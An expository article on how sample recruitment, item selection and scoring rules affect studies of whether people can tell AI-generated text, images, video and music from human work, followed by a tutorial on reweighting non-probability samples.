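In a Turing test, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and an AI system and then decides which is the person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports results from two groups. The first was 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, who received course credit and had an average age of 21. The second was 158 Prolific members, who received $13.75 and had an average age of 39. Participants took turns as the interrogator and as the person being questioned, and each conversation lasted up to five minutes.

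The AI was one of four systems, including ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen ran two of the systems with and without a "persona", instructions to write like an introverted 19-year-old who spends a lot of time online. The table shows how often interrogators correctly picked the human, calculated from the published counts.

| AI system | Students | Prolific members |
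|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 31% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 72% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 74% | 53% |
| ELIZA | 82% | 73% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 83% | 75% |
| All games | 61% | 47% |

The students did better against every system. Their overall lead of 14 points is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but some of the gaps for individual systems, such as GPT-4.5 with a persona, could be.

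Whether some systems passed also depended on the group. Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators are not significantly better than chance at picking the human. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 both passed with the Prolific members and failed with the students. Llama 3.1 with a persona passed in both groups, but only the Prolific members picked it as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person. The result for GPT-4.5 with a persona is the most secure, because both groups mistook it for the human in more than two-thirds of games.

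But the two groups did not take quite the same test. Students questioned other students, and Prolific members questioned other Prolific members. The students may therefore have been better interrogators, or their fellow students may have been easier to recognise as human. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students benefited from common ground, such as knowing the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus. The researchers also gave the AI systems slightly different background information in each study, including the psychology timetable in the student study and the payment for participants in the Prolific study.

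If common ground explains the gap, students would lose much of their advantage when questioning people from the other group. Researchers could test this by having each group question people from both groups. Without such a test, the 61% is evidence only of how well students recognise fellow students, not people in general.

Jones and Bergen also found that age, knowledge of language models and frequency of chatbot use had no significant effect on accuracy in either group, and they conclude that the ability to detect AI is fairly uniform across the population. The 14-point gap between their two groups is a reason to doubt this. Nearly all the students were about the same age, so an effect of age was unlikely to show up among them.

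In an earlier public online test, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) found instead that people who knew more about language models were more accurate, as were those who had played more games. The format was easier for the AI because the interrogator talked to either a person or a machine and could not compare the two directly. The participants were also volunteers, who may have varied more in their knowledge of AI. Either difference could explain why knowledge mattered in this experiment but not in the later one.

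### Choosing people who are good at the test

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) report the widest gap between groups, in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*. They hired freelancers to pick out the AI-written texts among 60 articles, half written by GPT-4o and half by professional journalists. Four "nonexperts", who did not use AI for writing, flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones, for an overall accuracy of about 52%. Five "experts", who often used AI for writing, flagged 93% of the AI articles and 3% of the human ones, for an overall accuracy of about 95%.

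The researchers selected the experts partly for their scores, so we can't conclude that using AI for writing raises accuracy by 43 points. They began with five people, one of whom scored almost perfectly and happened to edit AI-written text every day. They then recruited ten more people with similar experience and gave them five of the hardest articles. Only those who got at least four right could continue, and they then had to get at least 54 of the 60 articles right to count as experts. Five people passed the first stage and four passed the second.

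An average above 90% was therefore guaranteed. The four new experts averaged about 94%, but the average for all ten recruits would have been about 68% if the six who were rejected had averaged 50%, or about 86% if they had averaged 80%. Both figures are well above the nonexperts' 52%, so experience with AI writing probably does help, but by less than the published comparison suggests.

Russell and colleagues acknowledge this selection and say they were looking for the upper limit of human performance, so their method makes sense. The experts' majority vote was right on 299 of 300 articles across five experiments, which is strong evidence that some people can detect AI writing extremely well. We can infer little from it about how well frequent users do on average, and nothing about how many people this skilled a typical sample contains.

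The relevant experience also seems to be quite specific. The four nonexperts included a writer and a copywriter, and one of the four used chatbots daily, but not for writing. A survey question about how often people use AI would have grouped that person with the experts. This may be one reason chatbot use did not predict accuracy in the Turing test, although judging a conversation is also a different task from judging an article.

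Even among the experts, one scored far below the average. When the researchers switched to articles by a newer model, OpenAI's o1-pro, four of the five experts still caught at least 90% of them. The fifth caught 17%, and none once the model was told to avoid typical signs of AI writing.

### When the instructions change as well

Comparisons between separate studies are less reliable, because the studies usually differ in more than their participants. In *Diverse Misinformation*, Lovato, St-Onge and colleagues (2022) showed two ten-second clips to each of 2,016 Americans from a Qualtrics survey panel, who thought they were rating how people communicate. After the participants had watched both clips, the researchers explained what deepfakes are and asked whether each clip was real. Participants answered correctly 51% of the time.

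Lovato and colleagues compare this result with the deepfake experiment in which Prolific members scored 66%. The clips came from related collections, but the Prolific members knew from the start to look for fakes, which is the obvious explanation for the 15-point gap. They also came from a different kind of panel. In Cohen and colleagues' vocabulary and memory tests, members of commercial panels, including Qualtrics, scored 7 to 11 points below members of crowdsourcing platforms. Those tests measured other skills, but a difference of that size in deepfake detection would account for about half of the gap or more. The Qualtrics participants also had to judge the clips from memory, and saw two of them instead of 20. Lovato and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiment did not vary whether participants were warned about fakes.

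Evidence from a single platform suggests that the instructions matter. In a later experiment with the political speeches, Groh and colleagues asked 200 Prolific members only what came to mind after each item. Participants voiced suspicion about 32% of the fake videos with sound and 6% of the real ones. If saying nothing counts as judging a video real, they were right about 63% of the time. Other Prolific members who were asked directly whether the same speeches were fake were right 74% of the time on video with sound, which is 11 points higher. This difference is a rough estimate, since people can have doubts that they don't write down, but different instructions could plausibly explain most of the gap that Lovato and colleagues report.

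Warnings can also make people more suspicious of both real and fake items. The same 200 people were randomly assigned to see an obvious deepfake either at the start or at the end. Those who saw it first voiced suspicion more often, by about 7 points for fake items and about 6 points for real ones. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, another experiment that varied the warning, nearly half of the participants who knew that at least one video was fake picked more than one, and only 22% picked just the single fake.

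Bray and colleagues make a similar objection to a study of AI-generated faces by Nightingale and Farid. One group scored 48%, and another, which received a short tutorial and feedback, scored 59%. Nightingale and Farid had not assigned people to the groups at random, so the second group might have been better to begin with. Random assignment solves this problem when researchers compare instructions, but not when they compare recruitment sources, because they can't randomly assign a person to be a student or a regular reader of technology news. The best available alternative is to give several groups the same test, with the same instructions and pay, at the same time.

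### Which group is closer to the public?

Like the panels that Cohen and colleagues compared, these groups aren't probability samples, so it isn't clear which is closest to the public. On transcripts, the recruits scored 57% and the visitors 43%, so at least one group must be 7 or more points away from the score the public would get.

The general public's score may not lie between the two groups' scores. The students and the Prolific members in the Turing test had all chosen to take part in research, and both groups were probably more used to chatting online than the average adult. If that experience helps people recognise an AI, the public could score lower than either group, in which case the average of the two scores would be too high.

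The Prolific recruits might score higher on the political speeches than American adults as a whole would. Only 3% of the recruits were over 64, compared with about a fifth of American adults. In the experiment that did not mention fakes, people in their thirties voiced suspicion of 43% of the fake items, while those aged 60 or over did so for only 20%. Tang and colleagues also found that Prolific members knew much more about online privacy than Pew's random sample of the public. But the age pattern comes from a small, unplanned analysis, and knowing what "https" means is a different skill from recognising a fake Biden speech. Measuring the gap between the recruits' 57% and the public's score would require giving the same transcripts to a probability sample.

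## Do the published studies show that people cannot detect AI content?

In most of the studies discussed below, participants did better than guessing at telling AI-made images, videos or music from the real thing, though sometimes only slightly, despite frequent headlines that people can no longer do so. Their scores depended heavily on which items the researchers chose and how the answers were marked, and few of the samples could support a claim about the public.

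### Microsoft's "Real or Not" quiz

Roca and colleagues report 62% accuracy for this quiz, based on people who played between 1 and 8 August 2024. In each game, players judged 15 images drawn at random from about 350 real images and 700 AI-generated ones. The analysis covers only completed games, which would make the average too high if struggling players were more likely to give up. The published totals are slightly inconsistent, since 17,340 completed games would contain 260,100 judgements, not the published 287,000.

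Of the 287,000 images that players judged, 193,779 were AI-generated. Someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored 67.5%, more than 5 points above the average player.

The players did have some skill. They recognised 63% of the AI-generated images, and the published totals imply that they recognised about 60% of the real ones. Overall, they answered "AI" about 55% of the time. Someone who gave that answer equally often but at random would have scored 52%, about 10 points lower than the players.

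The share of AI-generated items, or base rate, matters even more outside a quiz. Suppose that one in ten images in a news feed is AI-generated, and that people judge them as well as the players did. Out of 1,000 images, they would flag 63 of the 100 AI-generated ones and 360 of the 900 real ones. Only 15% of the flagged images would be AI-generated, compared with about 77% in the quiz.

Microsoft collected no personal data about the players, so nobody can reweight the result to match a population. Reweighting by age, for example, requires a separate score for each age group. Suppose 10% of the players were over 60, compared with 25% of the target population. If the older players averaged 50% and everyone else 63.3%, reweighting would lower the overall score from 62% to 60%. If both groups averaged 62%, the overall score would stay the same. The quiz data fit both possibilities. Finding out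 the players' overall age mix later would not help, because it would not show which answers came from older players.

Some claims can be supported without a precise human score. Roca and colleagues report that Microsoft's own detection tool was right more than 95% of the time on both real and AI-generated images. It scored more than 30 percentage points higher than the players, a gap that is probably too large for selection bias to explain.

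### The images or the people?

Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, had 165 people judge sets of 20 images on a website. They averaged 54% correct, with a standard error of about one point, so even these participants did slightly better than guessing.

The participants also differed in ability. If they had all been equally good, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 11 points in their scores, but the actual figure was 14. The extra spread implies that their underlying accuracy had a standard deviation of 8 or 9 points. If underlying accuracy followed a bell curve, about one participant in six had an underlying accuracy above 62%.

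Kamali and colleagues found much higher accuracy, about 75%, among the 37,568 website visitors in the main phase of their experiment. Of the 15,205 people who judged at least ten images, more than 5,000 (34%) got nine or more of their first ten right. Guessing would have produced only about 160 such scores (about 1%). Even though people who kept going may have been better than those who stopped early, at least some people can clearly identify AI-generated images.

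The two averages differ by about 21 points. The images are an obvious explanation, because some were far harder than others. In Pavão's test, accuracy on individual images ranged from 26% to 87%. In Microsoft's quiz, the hardest image was a real photograph of American troops in Afghanistan, which players judged correctly 12.6% of the time. A researcher could therefore get a very different average from the same participants by choosing different images.

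To make his test difficult, Pavão ran each prompt several times in the image generator Midjourney and kept the most realistic results. He argues that people who post AI-generated images online do the same.

Kamali and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of selection. They took 39 of their hand-picked images, generated at least 11 new ones from each prompt, and showed all the new ones to website visitors. The hand-picked images were harder to identify as AI-generated than 84% of the new ones. When only 30–50% of visitors had recognised a hand-picked image, they recognised the new versions more often, by an average of 31 percentage points. When more than 80% had recognised it, the difference averaged only 4 points.

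The effect of careful selection is probably smaller than 31 points, because the images with very low detection rates include some that turned out unusually well by luck, and another attempt at the same prompt would usually look worse. Kamali and colleagues also selected their images, choosing their main set of 450 from more than 3,000, so the gap with Pavão's study isn't simply a difference between selected and unselected images. Pavão may have selected more strictly, and he used a newer version of Midjourney.

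Viewing time does not explain the gap. Pavão's participants took about seven seconds per image, while participants in the larger experiment were right 72% of the time after seeing an image for one second.

The best evidence that images alone can cause such a gap comes from Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*. They recruited 524 Prolific members and randomly assigned each of them to faces from one of five AI generators. Participants judged some faces singly and others in pairs, in which they had to pick the real one. These are the results before any training, averaged across the study's two training groups:

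| Generator | Year | Single faces | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 2020 | 57% | 62% |
| StyleGAN3 | 2021 | 65% | 67% |
| GRAM-HD | 2023 | 72% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2024 | 89% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 78% | 85% |

The participants came from the same source and were randomly assigned to a generator, so the range of more than 30 points must come almost entirely from the images. The scores for single faces are based on only about five fake and five real images per generator, but the scores for pairs show the same pattern.

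Faces from the oldest generator were the hardest to detect. Guo and colleagues suggest that the newer systems' polished, idealised style makes their faces easier to detect. Researchers could conclude that people are barely better than chance if they used only StyleGAN2 faces, or very good at detection if they used only Stable Diffusion 3.5 faces.

Differences between the participants may still explain part of the gap between Pavão's result and that of Kamali and colleagues. On the political speeches that Groh and colleagues tested, two groups' scores differed by up to 14 points. Even a difference that large would leave 7 points of the gap to be explained by the images and other conditions. Guo and colleagues found that people aged 18 to 24 did better than older participants, especially with the three newest generators, so the age mix of a sample can affect its score.

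Pavão recruited mainly through personal and professional networks and social media. He thinks his participants were unusually familiar with AI and that the public would do even worse. He did not measure their familiarity, but if he is right, the images must account for more than the whole gap. Even if he is wrong, they probably account for most of it, though confirming this would require showing his images to the other experiment's visitors.

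A different small convenience sample gave almost the opposite result. Chen and Goh (2026), in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, recruited 195 people aged 21 to 40 through a poster on social media and other participants. Each person judged four videos of public figures, and they averaged 76% accuracy. Most participants were in their twenties, and some may have seen the videos before, because the researchers collected them from public sources such as YouTube. Both this result and Pavão's are weak evidence about the public, but a headline writer could use them to support opposite claims about whether people can spot fakes.

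Studies with similar scores can have opposite headlines. The subtitle of *Warning* (2023) states that humans "cannot reliably detect" speech deepfakes, although participants answered correctly about three-quarters of the time. The subtitle is fair if "reliably" means nearly always, but it does not mean that people are guessing. Many participants' combined answers about each clip were about as accurate as the best automated detectors, which would be impossible if everyone were answering at random.

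### When one mistake counts as failure

The music streaming service Deezer (2025) commissioned the polling company Ipsos to survey 9,000 people in eight countries, and announced that 97% of them could not tell AI-generated music from human-made music. Reuters' *Are you listening to bots?* (2025) applied the 97% figure to "listeners".

Each participant heard three tracks. Two were AI-generated, and the third was an excerpt from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). Anyone who misjudged even one track counted as a failure, O'Brien explains in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*.

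If everyone had tossed a coin for each of the three tracks, 12.5% (½ × ½ × ½) would have got all three right and 87.5% would have failed. The actual failure rate was 97%, which is worse than guessing, so an inability to hear the difference can't explain it on its own.

One possible explanation is that many people who were unsure gave the same answer for all three tracks, which had to be wrong at least once because the test included both AI-generated and real music. Another is that one track was misleading. O'Brien played the same tracks to ten people, and several told him that one song was so obviously AI-generated that they suspected a trick and called it real. Only one of the ten got all three right, but 43% of their individual answers were correct.

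We can infer very little about average accuracy from the 97% figure. The average would be 68%, higher than in Microsoft's quiz, if everyone who failed had got two tracks right, and 3% if they had got all three wrong. In a different test, described by Scientific American, people heard pairs of songs and were asked which was AI-generated. They chose correctly 53% of the time, which suggests that AI-generated music is hard to recognise, but the failure rate was 47%, far below 97%.

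The all-or-nothing rule becomes harsher as a test gets longer. The table shows how often people would get a perfect score if they had the same chance of being right on every item:

| Accuracy on each item | Perfect score on 3 items | Perfect score on 10 items |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 34% | 3% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% |

On a ten-item test, nearly two-thirds of people with 90% accuracy would count as unable to detect AI content.

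iProov's *Most Consumers Can’t Identify AI-Generated Fakes; Take the Deepfake Detection Test* (2025) relies on the same rule. The company, which sells identity verification, tested 2,000 British and American consumers on real and fake images and videos. Only 0.1% of them, or about two people, got everything right.

The announcement does not give the number of items, so the figure is almost impossible to interpret. With ten items, guessing would produce about two perfect scores among 2,000 people. With 20, it would produce a perfect score only about once in a million attempts, so two would be strong evidence of skill. The announcement also does not explain how the company recruited the participants, so readers can't judge how well the participants represent consumers in either country.

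The British consumer organisation Which? published enough detail to recover an average. In March 2026, the polling company Deltapoll showed 514 adults three videos each from a set of two real and two fake ones. The press release emphasised that 70% failed to identify all three correctly. It also gave the shares who got one right and none right, from which the rest of the distribution follows:

| Videos judged correctly | Participants | Expected from guessing |
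|---|---|---|
| Three | 30% | 12.5% |
| Two | 41% | 37.5% |
| One | 21% | 37.5% |
| None | 8% | 12.5% |

These participants could detect deepfakes to some extent. Their average accuracy was about 64%, and they got a perfect score more than twice as often as guessing would predict. The headline figure of 70%, which sounds like evidence that people can't detect deepfakes, comes from the same data.

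The Deezer and Which? samples probably represented the public better than the visitors to a quiz website did. Deezer's survey used quotas to make its sample nationally proportional, though it left out everyone over 65. Deltapoll weighted the Which? results to match British adults. Both surveys were online, and neither company reports choosing participants at random, so some selection bias probably remained.

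Even a perfect sample of people would not have solved the other problem, the tiny number of items, because a claim about people and AI content needs a suitable sample of both. Testing 9,000 people on three rock tracks gives a precise measure of how they respond to those tracks, but little evidence of how they would respond to AI-generated music in general.

### What the meta-analyses average

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, which reduces the influence of any one set of images or participants. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. The abstract of their preprint, *As good as chance*, reports these averages:

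| Type of deepfake | Average accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62% | 38–83% |
| Video | 57% | 48–67% |
| Image | 53% | 42–65% |
| Text | 52% | 37–66% |
| All | 56% | 49–62% |

The preprint concludes that performance is "consistently at chance level", because every interval includes 50%. But the overall interval also includes 62%, which was the score in Microsoft's quiz, and the interval for audio ranges from far worse than chance to very good. The results are compatible with guessing, but they do not show that people are guessing.

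In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion from almost the same average. Across 36 studies with 13,197 participants, people identified real and fake faces with 56.1% accuracy, significantly above chance. Results varied greatly between studies, and people were more accurate on real faces than on fake ones.

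If people tend to call things real, their scores depend on the share of items that are fake. *As good as chance* also estimates, from a separate set of results, that people have a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake. This is consistent with its overall average of about 55.5% if people recognise 72% of real items and the test has equal numbers of real and fake items. The same people would score about 50% on the mix of images in Microsoft's quiz and 69% on a news feed in which one item in ten was fake.

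Neither meta-analysis settles how recruitment affects accuracy. Researchers could investigate this by treating recruitment as a moderator, a feature of studies that might explain why their results differ. Recruitment is not among the analyses listed in the abstract of *As good as chance* (type of media and strategies for improving detection) or among those listed by Stockner and colleagues (publication year, study quality, type of deepfake and the way participants answered).

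Pooling studies cannot remove a bias that they share. Suppose the public would average 60% accuracy at detecting AI content, and that volunteers for detection studies typically score 4 points higher. Each study also has its own errors, which tend to cancel out as more studies are added. The shared 4 points remain, so the pooled average settles near 64%. Biases in opposite directions would partly cancel, but nobody has shown that they balance in the published studies.

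Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed 40 studies and decided they were too different to pool. The studies had between 19 and 11,088 participants and scored them in different ways. In the 2021 deepfake experiment by Groh and colleagues, for example, someone who was 82% confident in a correct answer earned 0.82 of a point. A person who was always right but never more than 82% confident would therefore score at most 82%, while a count of correct answers would give 100%.

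Somoray and colleagues collected recruitment details, but the original studies did not always describe their participants well. Of the studies that surveyed people at a single point in time, only half clearly described the participants and setting, and only one had clear criteria for who could take part.

Even if better records made it possible to compare studies of students, panel members and website visitors, it would be hard to tell how much of any difference in accuracy came from recruitment, because the studies also use different images. Guo and colleagues found that images alone can change accuracy by more than 30 points.

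## How much of the error can reweighting remove?

Researchers who can't recruit a representative sample often reweight the one they have. They count some participants more than others so that the sample matches the target population on chosen characteristics, such as age and education. Reweighting removes only the part of the selection bias that those characteristics explain.

Suppose 1,000 panel members take a reasoning test. Graduates make up 60% of the panel but only 35% of the population. Graduates average 70% and everyone else averages 58%, so the raw average is 0.60 × 70 + 0.40 × 58 = 65.2%.

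### Matching known totals

Post-stratification divides the participants into groups, averages the scores in each group, and combines the averages in the proportions found in the population:

**estimate = sum over groups of (population share × group average)**

For the panel, this gives 0.35 × 70 + 0.65 × 58 = 62.2%, three points below the raw average. This is the same as weighting each graduate by 0.35/0.60, or about 0.58, and everyone else by 0.65/0.40, or about 1.63.

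The adjustment makes the estimate noisier, because 400 people now determine 65% of the result. Kish's effective sample size measures this loss of precision. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 793, so the weighted average is about as noisy as an unweighted average of 793 people.

Post-stratifying on several characteristics requires the population share of every combination, such as graduates over 50. Researchers who know only the separate totals can use raking, which matches one characteristic at a time, repeating until all of them fit. Suppose 400 of the panel's 600 graduates and 300 of its 400 non-graduates are under 50, but only half of the population is. Raking would lower the panel's weighted share of people under 50 from 70% to 50% while also matching the population's share of graduates.

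| Step | Graduates | Under 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Before weighting | 60% | 70% |
| Match education | 35% | 72% |
| Match age | 37% | 50% |
| Match education again | 35% | 50.2% |

A few more rounds of raking would make both totals almost exact, but the combinations can still be wrong. Older non-graduates make up 10% of this panel and about 30% after raking. If they are really 35% of the population, raking cannot correct the shortfall, because it uses only the two totals, which already match.

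### Estimating each person's chance of taking part

Another approach is to treat the panel as a random sample whose selection probabilities are unknown, and to estimate them. Elliott and Valliant (2017), in *Inference for Nonprobability Samples*, call this quasi-randomisation. Inverse-probability weighting then divides by each participant's estimated chance of taking part, written π:

**estimate = sum of (score / π) ÷ sum of (1 / π)**

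If the population is 250 million adults, 600 of the 87.5 million graduates took part, or about 6.9 per million. Of the 162.5 million non-graduates, 400 took part, or about 2.5 per million. Each graduate in the panel therefore represents about 146,000 people, and each non-graduate about 406,000. The estimate is again 62.2%, because this method is equivalent to post-stratification when there is only one characteristic. It is more useful when researchers have many characteristics and need a statistical model to combine them.

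The panel alone can't reveal these chances, since everyone in it took part. Chen, Li and Wu (2018), in *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*, also use a reference sample, which is a probability sample with data on the same characteristics. Its members don't need to have taken the test. The method chooses values of π so that the expected number of participants of each kind, calculated from the reference sample, equals the actual number in the panel. If a reference sample of 1,000 adults contains 350 graduates, and each stands for 250,000 people, then 350 × 250,000 × π must equal 600, the number of graduates in the panel, so π is again 6.9 in a million.

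Chen and colleagues warn against the shortcut of pooling the two samples, estimating each person's chance of having come from the panel, and weighting by the inverse of that chance. In the example, the pool contains 950 graduates and 1,050 other people, so the weighting would make the panel resemble a pool that is 47.5% graduates. The estimate would be 63.7%, and only half of the error from having too many graduates would be removed.

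### Predicting the scores of people who were not tested

Researchers can model the scores instead of modelling who takes part. Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) is a popular way to do this when there are too many groups for simple averages. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues used it in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* to analyse a survey of Xbox players before the 2012 US presidential election. They divided voters into 176,256 possible combinations of sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. The survey had 345,858 respondents, or about two per combination, and some combinations would have had nobody.

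MRP handles this by estimating an effect for each category, such as being over 65 or living in Ohio, and adding up the effects that apply to each combination. The model pulls the effects of categories with little data towards zero. Suppose two participants in a test are over 75 and score 20 points higher than their other characteristics predict. If the standard deviation is 15 points for individual scores and 5 points for age effects, the model would estimate that being over 75 adds only about 3.6 points. With 100 such participants, the estimate would be about 18 points.

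The last step is ordinary post-stratification, using predicted averages instead of observed ones. Both groups in the graduate example contain hundreds of people, so MRP would barely change their averages and would again give about 62.2%.

Doubly robust estimators combine a model of the scores with a model of who takes part. They predict everyone's score from the reference sample, then use the panel to correct the predictions:

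**estimate = average predicted score in the population + weighted average of (actual score − predicted score) in the panel**

The correction uses the inverse-probability weights. Suppose the score model ignores education and predicts 65.2% for everyone. The panel's graduates score 4.8 points above the prediction, and the others score 7.2 points below it. Weighting these differences by population shares gives a correction of 0.35 × 4.8 − 0.65 × 7.2 = −3.0 points, which brings the estimate back to 62.2%.

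| Model of who takes part | Model of scores | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Uses education | Uses education | 62.2% |
| Uses education | Ignores education | 62.2% |
| Ignores education | Uses education | 62.2% |
| Ignores education | Ignores education | 65.2% |

The method is called "doubly robust" because only one of the two models has to be right. In simulations, Chen and colleagues omitted one relevant characteristic from one model or the other. Inverse-probability weighting failed when the characteristic was missing from the model of who takes part, and prediction failed when it was missing from the model of scores. The doubly robust estimator did well in both cases. But Chen and colleagues did not test omitting the characteristic from both models, as happens when nobody has measured it.

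### What all of these methods assume

All of these methods require two assumptions. One is that, among people with the same measured characteristics, taking part is unrelated to the score. The other is that every kind of person in the target population has some chance of being in the sample. Cornesse, Blom and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Conceptual Approaches and Empirical Evidence*, point out that probability surveys also need these conditions. Random selection gives a reason to expect them to hold, whereas with a convenience sample the researcher has to rely on beliefs about how participants differ from everyone else.

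In the graduate example, the first assumption means that graduates in the panel score the same on average as other graduates, and likewise for non-graduates. Suppose instead that participants score 6 points higher than non-participants with the same education, perhaps because people who like puzzles are more likely to join. Almost nobody in the population took part, so graduates in the population average about 64% and non-graduates about 52%. The true average is then 0.35 × 64 + 0.65 × 52 = 56.2%.

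The raw average was therefore 9 points too high, and weighting removed 3 of them. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 15 points, the usual 95% confidence interval for the weighted average runs from about 61.2% to 63.2%. The true average is 5 points below the lower end of that interval. The effective sample size is 793 by Kish's measure, but a random sample of about six people would typically come as close to the true average.

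The gap could also go the other way, for example if panel members put in little effort.

| Participants compared with other people of the same education | True average | Error before weighting | Error after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points higher | 56.2% | +9 | +6 |
| No difference | 62.2% | +3 | 0 |
| 6 points lower | 68.2% | −3 | −6 |

If participants score lower than similar people outside the panel, weighting doubles the error, because the panel's excess of graduates had partly offset the low scores and weighting removes that offset. The panel's data are identical in all three cases, so no analysis of the scores can show which one applies.

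Reweighting can reverse a comparison with AI. An AI system that scored 64% would be below the panel's raw average but above its weighted average. If participants score 6 points lower than similar people, the system would be below the population average, and the weighted comparison would be wrong.

The second assumption fails for people who can't take part at all, such as those without internet access. Researchers can give more weight to older and less educated people who are online, but this helps only if similar people who are offline would score about the same. If 5% of adults are offline and would score 20 points lower on average than everyone else, leaving them out raises the average by one point. Chen and colleagues say that correcting for their absence requires additional information about them, which the panel can't provide.

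### Why the Xbox forecast worked

The Xbox survey shows how much reweighting can achieve when these assumptions are close to true. Men made up 93% of respondents but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of respondents but 19% of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election. Wang and colleagues applied MRP, and their estimate from the day before the election was within 0.6 percentage points of Barack Obama's actual share of the two-party vote. The median error for individual states was 1.8 points.

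The adjustment worked even for women aged 65 and over, who were presumably rare among Xbox players. The adjusted estimate of their support for Obama was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the exit poll.

Wang and colleagues did this analysis after the election, but in principle they could have produced the same estimates before it, because they took the make-up of the electorate from the 2008 exit polls. A single good national estimate could have been luck, though luck is a less likely explanation for good estimates across the states.

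The adjustment probably succeeded mainly because of the characteristics it used. Party, ideology and past vote predict a person's next vote extremely well, so once the model had accounted for them, Xbox players could differ only a little from other voters. In a follow-up analysis of the Xbox data, Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted for party as well as demographics and found that much of the apparent movement in the polls came from changes in how willing Democrats and Republicans were to respond. Few people had changed their minds.

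The equivalent for a reasoning test would be to know how each participant and the whole population did on a similar test four years earlier. Developers of a new AI benchmark rarely have such data. The success also came in electoral polling, where convenience samples have the best record. Baker and colleagues, in a passage quoted in *The Accuracy of Measurements with Probability and Nonprobability Survey Samples*, noted that such samples had often done well in that field but that the evidence was less clear in others.

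### What happened on other questions

Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, by Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), tested weighting on a wider range of subjects. It used more than 30,000 interviews from three opt-in panel companies and 24 questions for which high-quality federal surveys provided benchmark answers. The researchers compared raking, inverse-probability weighting, matching (which picks the panel members most similar to the people in a reference sample), and combinations of the three.

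Before weighting, the average error was 8.4 percentage points. Adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity, education and region reduced it to 7.6. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical Christianity removed another 1.4 points on average. The best procedure left an error of 6.0 points, so it removed only about 30% of the original error.

The method mattered much less than the choice of characteristics. More complex methods never improved on raking by more than 0.3 points. Larger samples did not help much either. With raking on the full set of characteristics, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews cut the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average bias stayed at 6.3 points. The study did not test MRP, which might have done better on some questions. But MRP relies on the same two assumptions, so it would not have corrected for unmeasured characteristics.

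The extra characteristics helped most where they were closely related to the question. For political engagement, such as voting, adjusting for demographics alone reduced the average error from 22.3 points to 19.4, and adding the political characteristics reduced it to 10.6. This is the same pattern as the Xbox result, on a smaller scale. One of the added characteristics was voter registration, which almost every US state requires for voting.

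Weighting made the estimates of personal finances worse. The panel members were better educated than the public but also poorer. According to Pew Research Center, the share whose household had received food stamps was 13 points too high before weighting. Adjusting for education gave more weight to people with less schooling, who tend to be poorer, which made the sample poorer still. Weighting a human baseline by education could also increase its error if the panel has too many graduates but its members try less hard than other people would. Pew Research Center also cites two earlier studies in which demographic weighting often barely reduced the bias and sometimes increased it.

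Chen and colleagues found that adjusting for a single characteristic can matter more than the choice of adjustment method. They reanalysed a 2015 Pew dataset of 9,301 people from nine opt-in samples, using two large government surveys as reference samples. With a basic set of characteristics, inverse-probability weighting, prediction and the doubly robust estimator gave almost the same estimates. One of the government surveys had also asked about volunteering. Adding that survey's extra characteristics substantially lowered the estimated share of adults active in school groups and service organisations. The researchers consider the lower figures more reliable. If they are right, the earlier agreement between the three methods was misleading, because all three lacked the same information.

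### Opt-in samples against probability panels

Probability panels also need weighting, because many of the people they invite decline. In 2021, Pew Research Center gave the same questions to about 5,000 people from each of three probability panels and three opt-in sources. Pew weighted each sample on 12 variables, including demographics, internet use, volunteering and voter registration. The opt-in samples also had quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and education.

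Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports an average error across 28 benchmarks of 5.8 points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the probability panels. The worst probability panel (3.0 points) was more accurate than the best opt-in sample (5.0). One of the three probability panels was Pew's own, so Pew had an interest in the outcome. Pew acknowledges in *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* that other benchmarks or another weighting scheme might have changed the samples' relative accuracy.

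The errors varied greatly between questions. All three opt-in samples estimated the candidates' shares of the 2020 vote with an average error below 2 points. But on average they overestimated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points and underestimated the share who had worked for pay in the previous week by 12. Checking a panel only against the election result would not have revealed these errors, so accuracy on one question is weak evidence that a panel will give the right average on a reasoning test.

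All three probability panels, however, overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, even though the weighting included voter registration and volunteering. The opt-in samples were within 3 points. People who agree to join a panel after receiving a letter seem to be unusually public-spirited, in ways that registration and volunteering don't fully capture. They may also be unusually willing to work through a long test.

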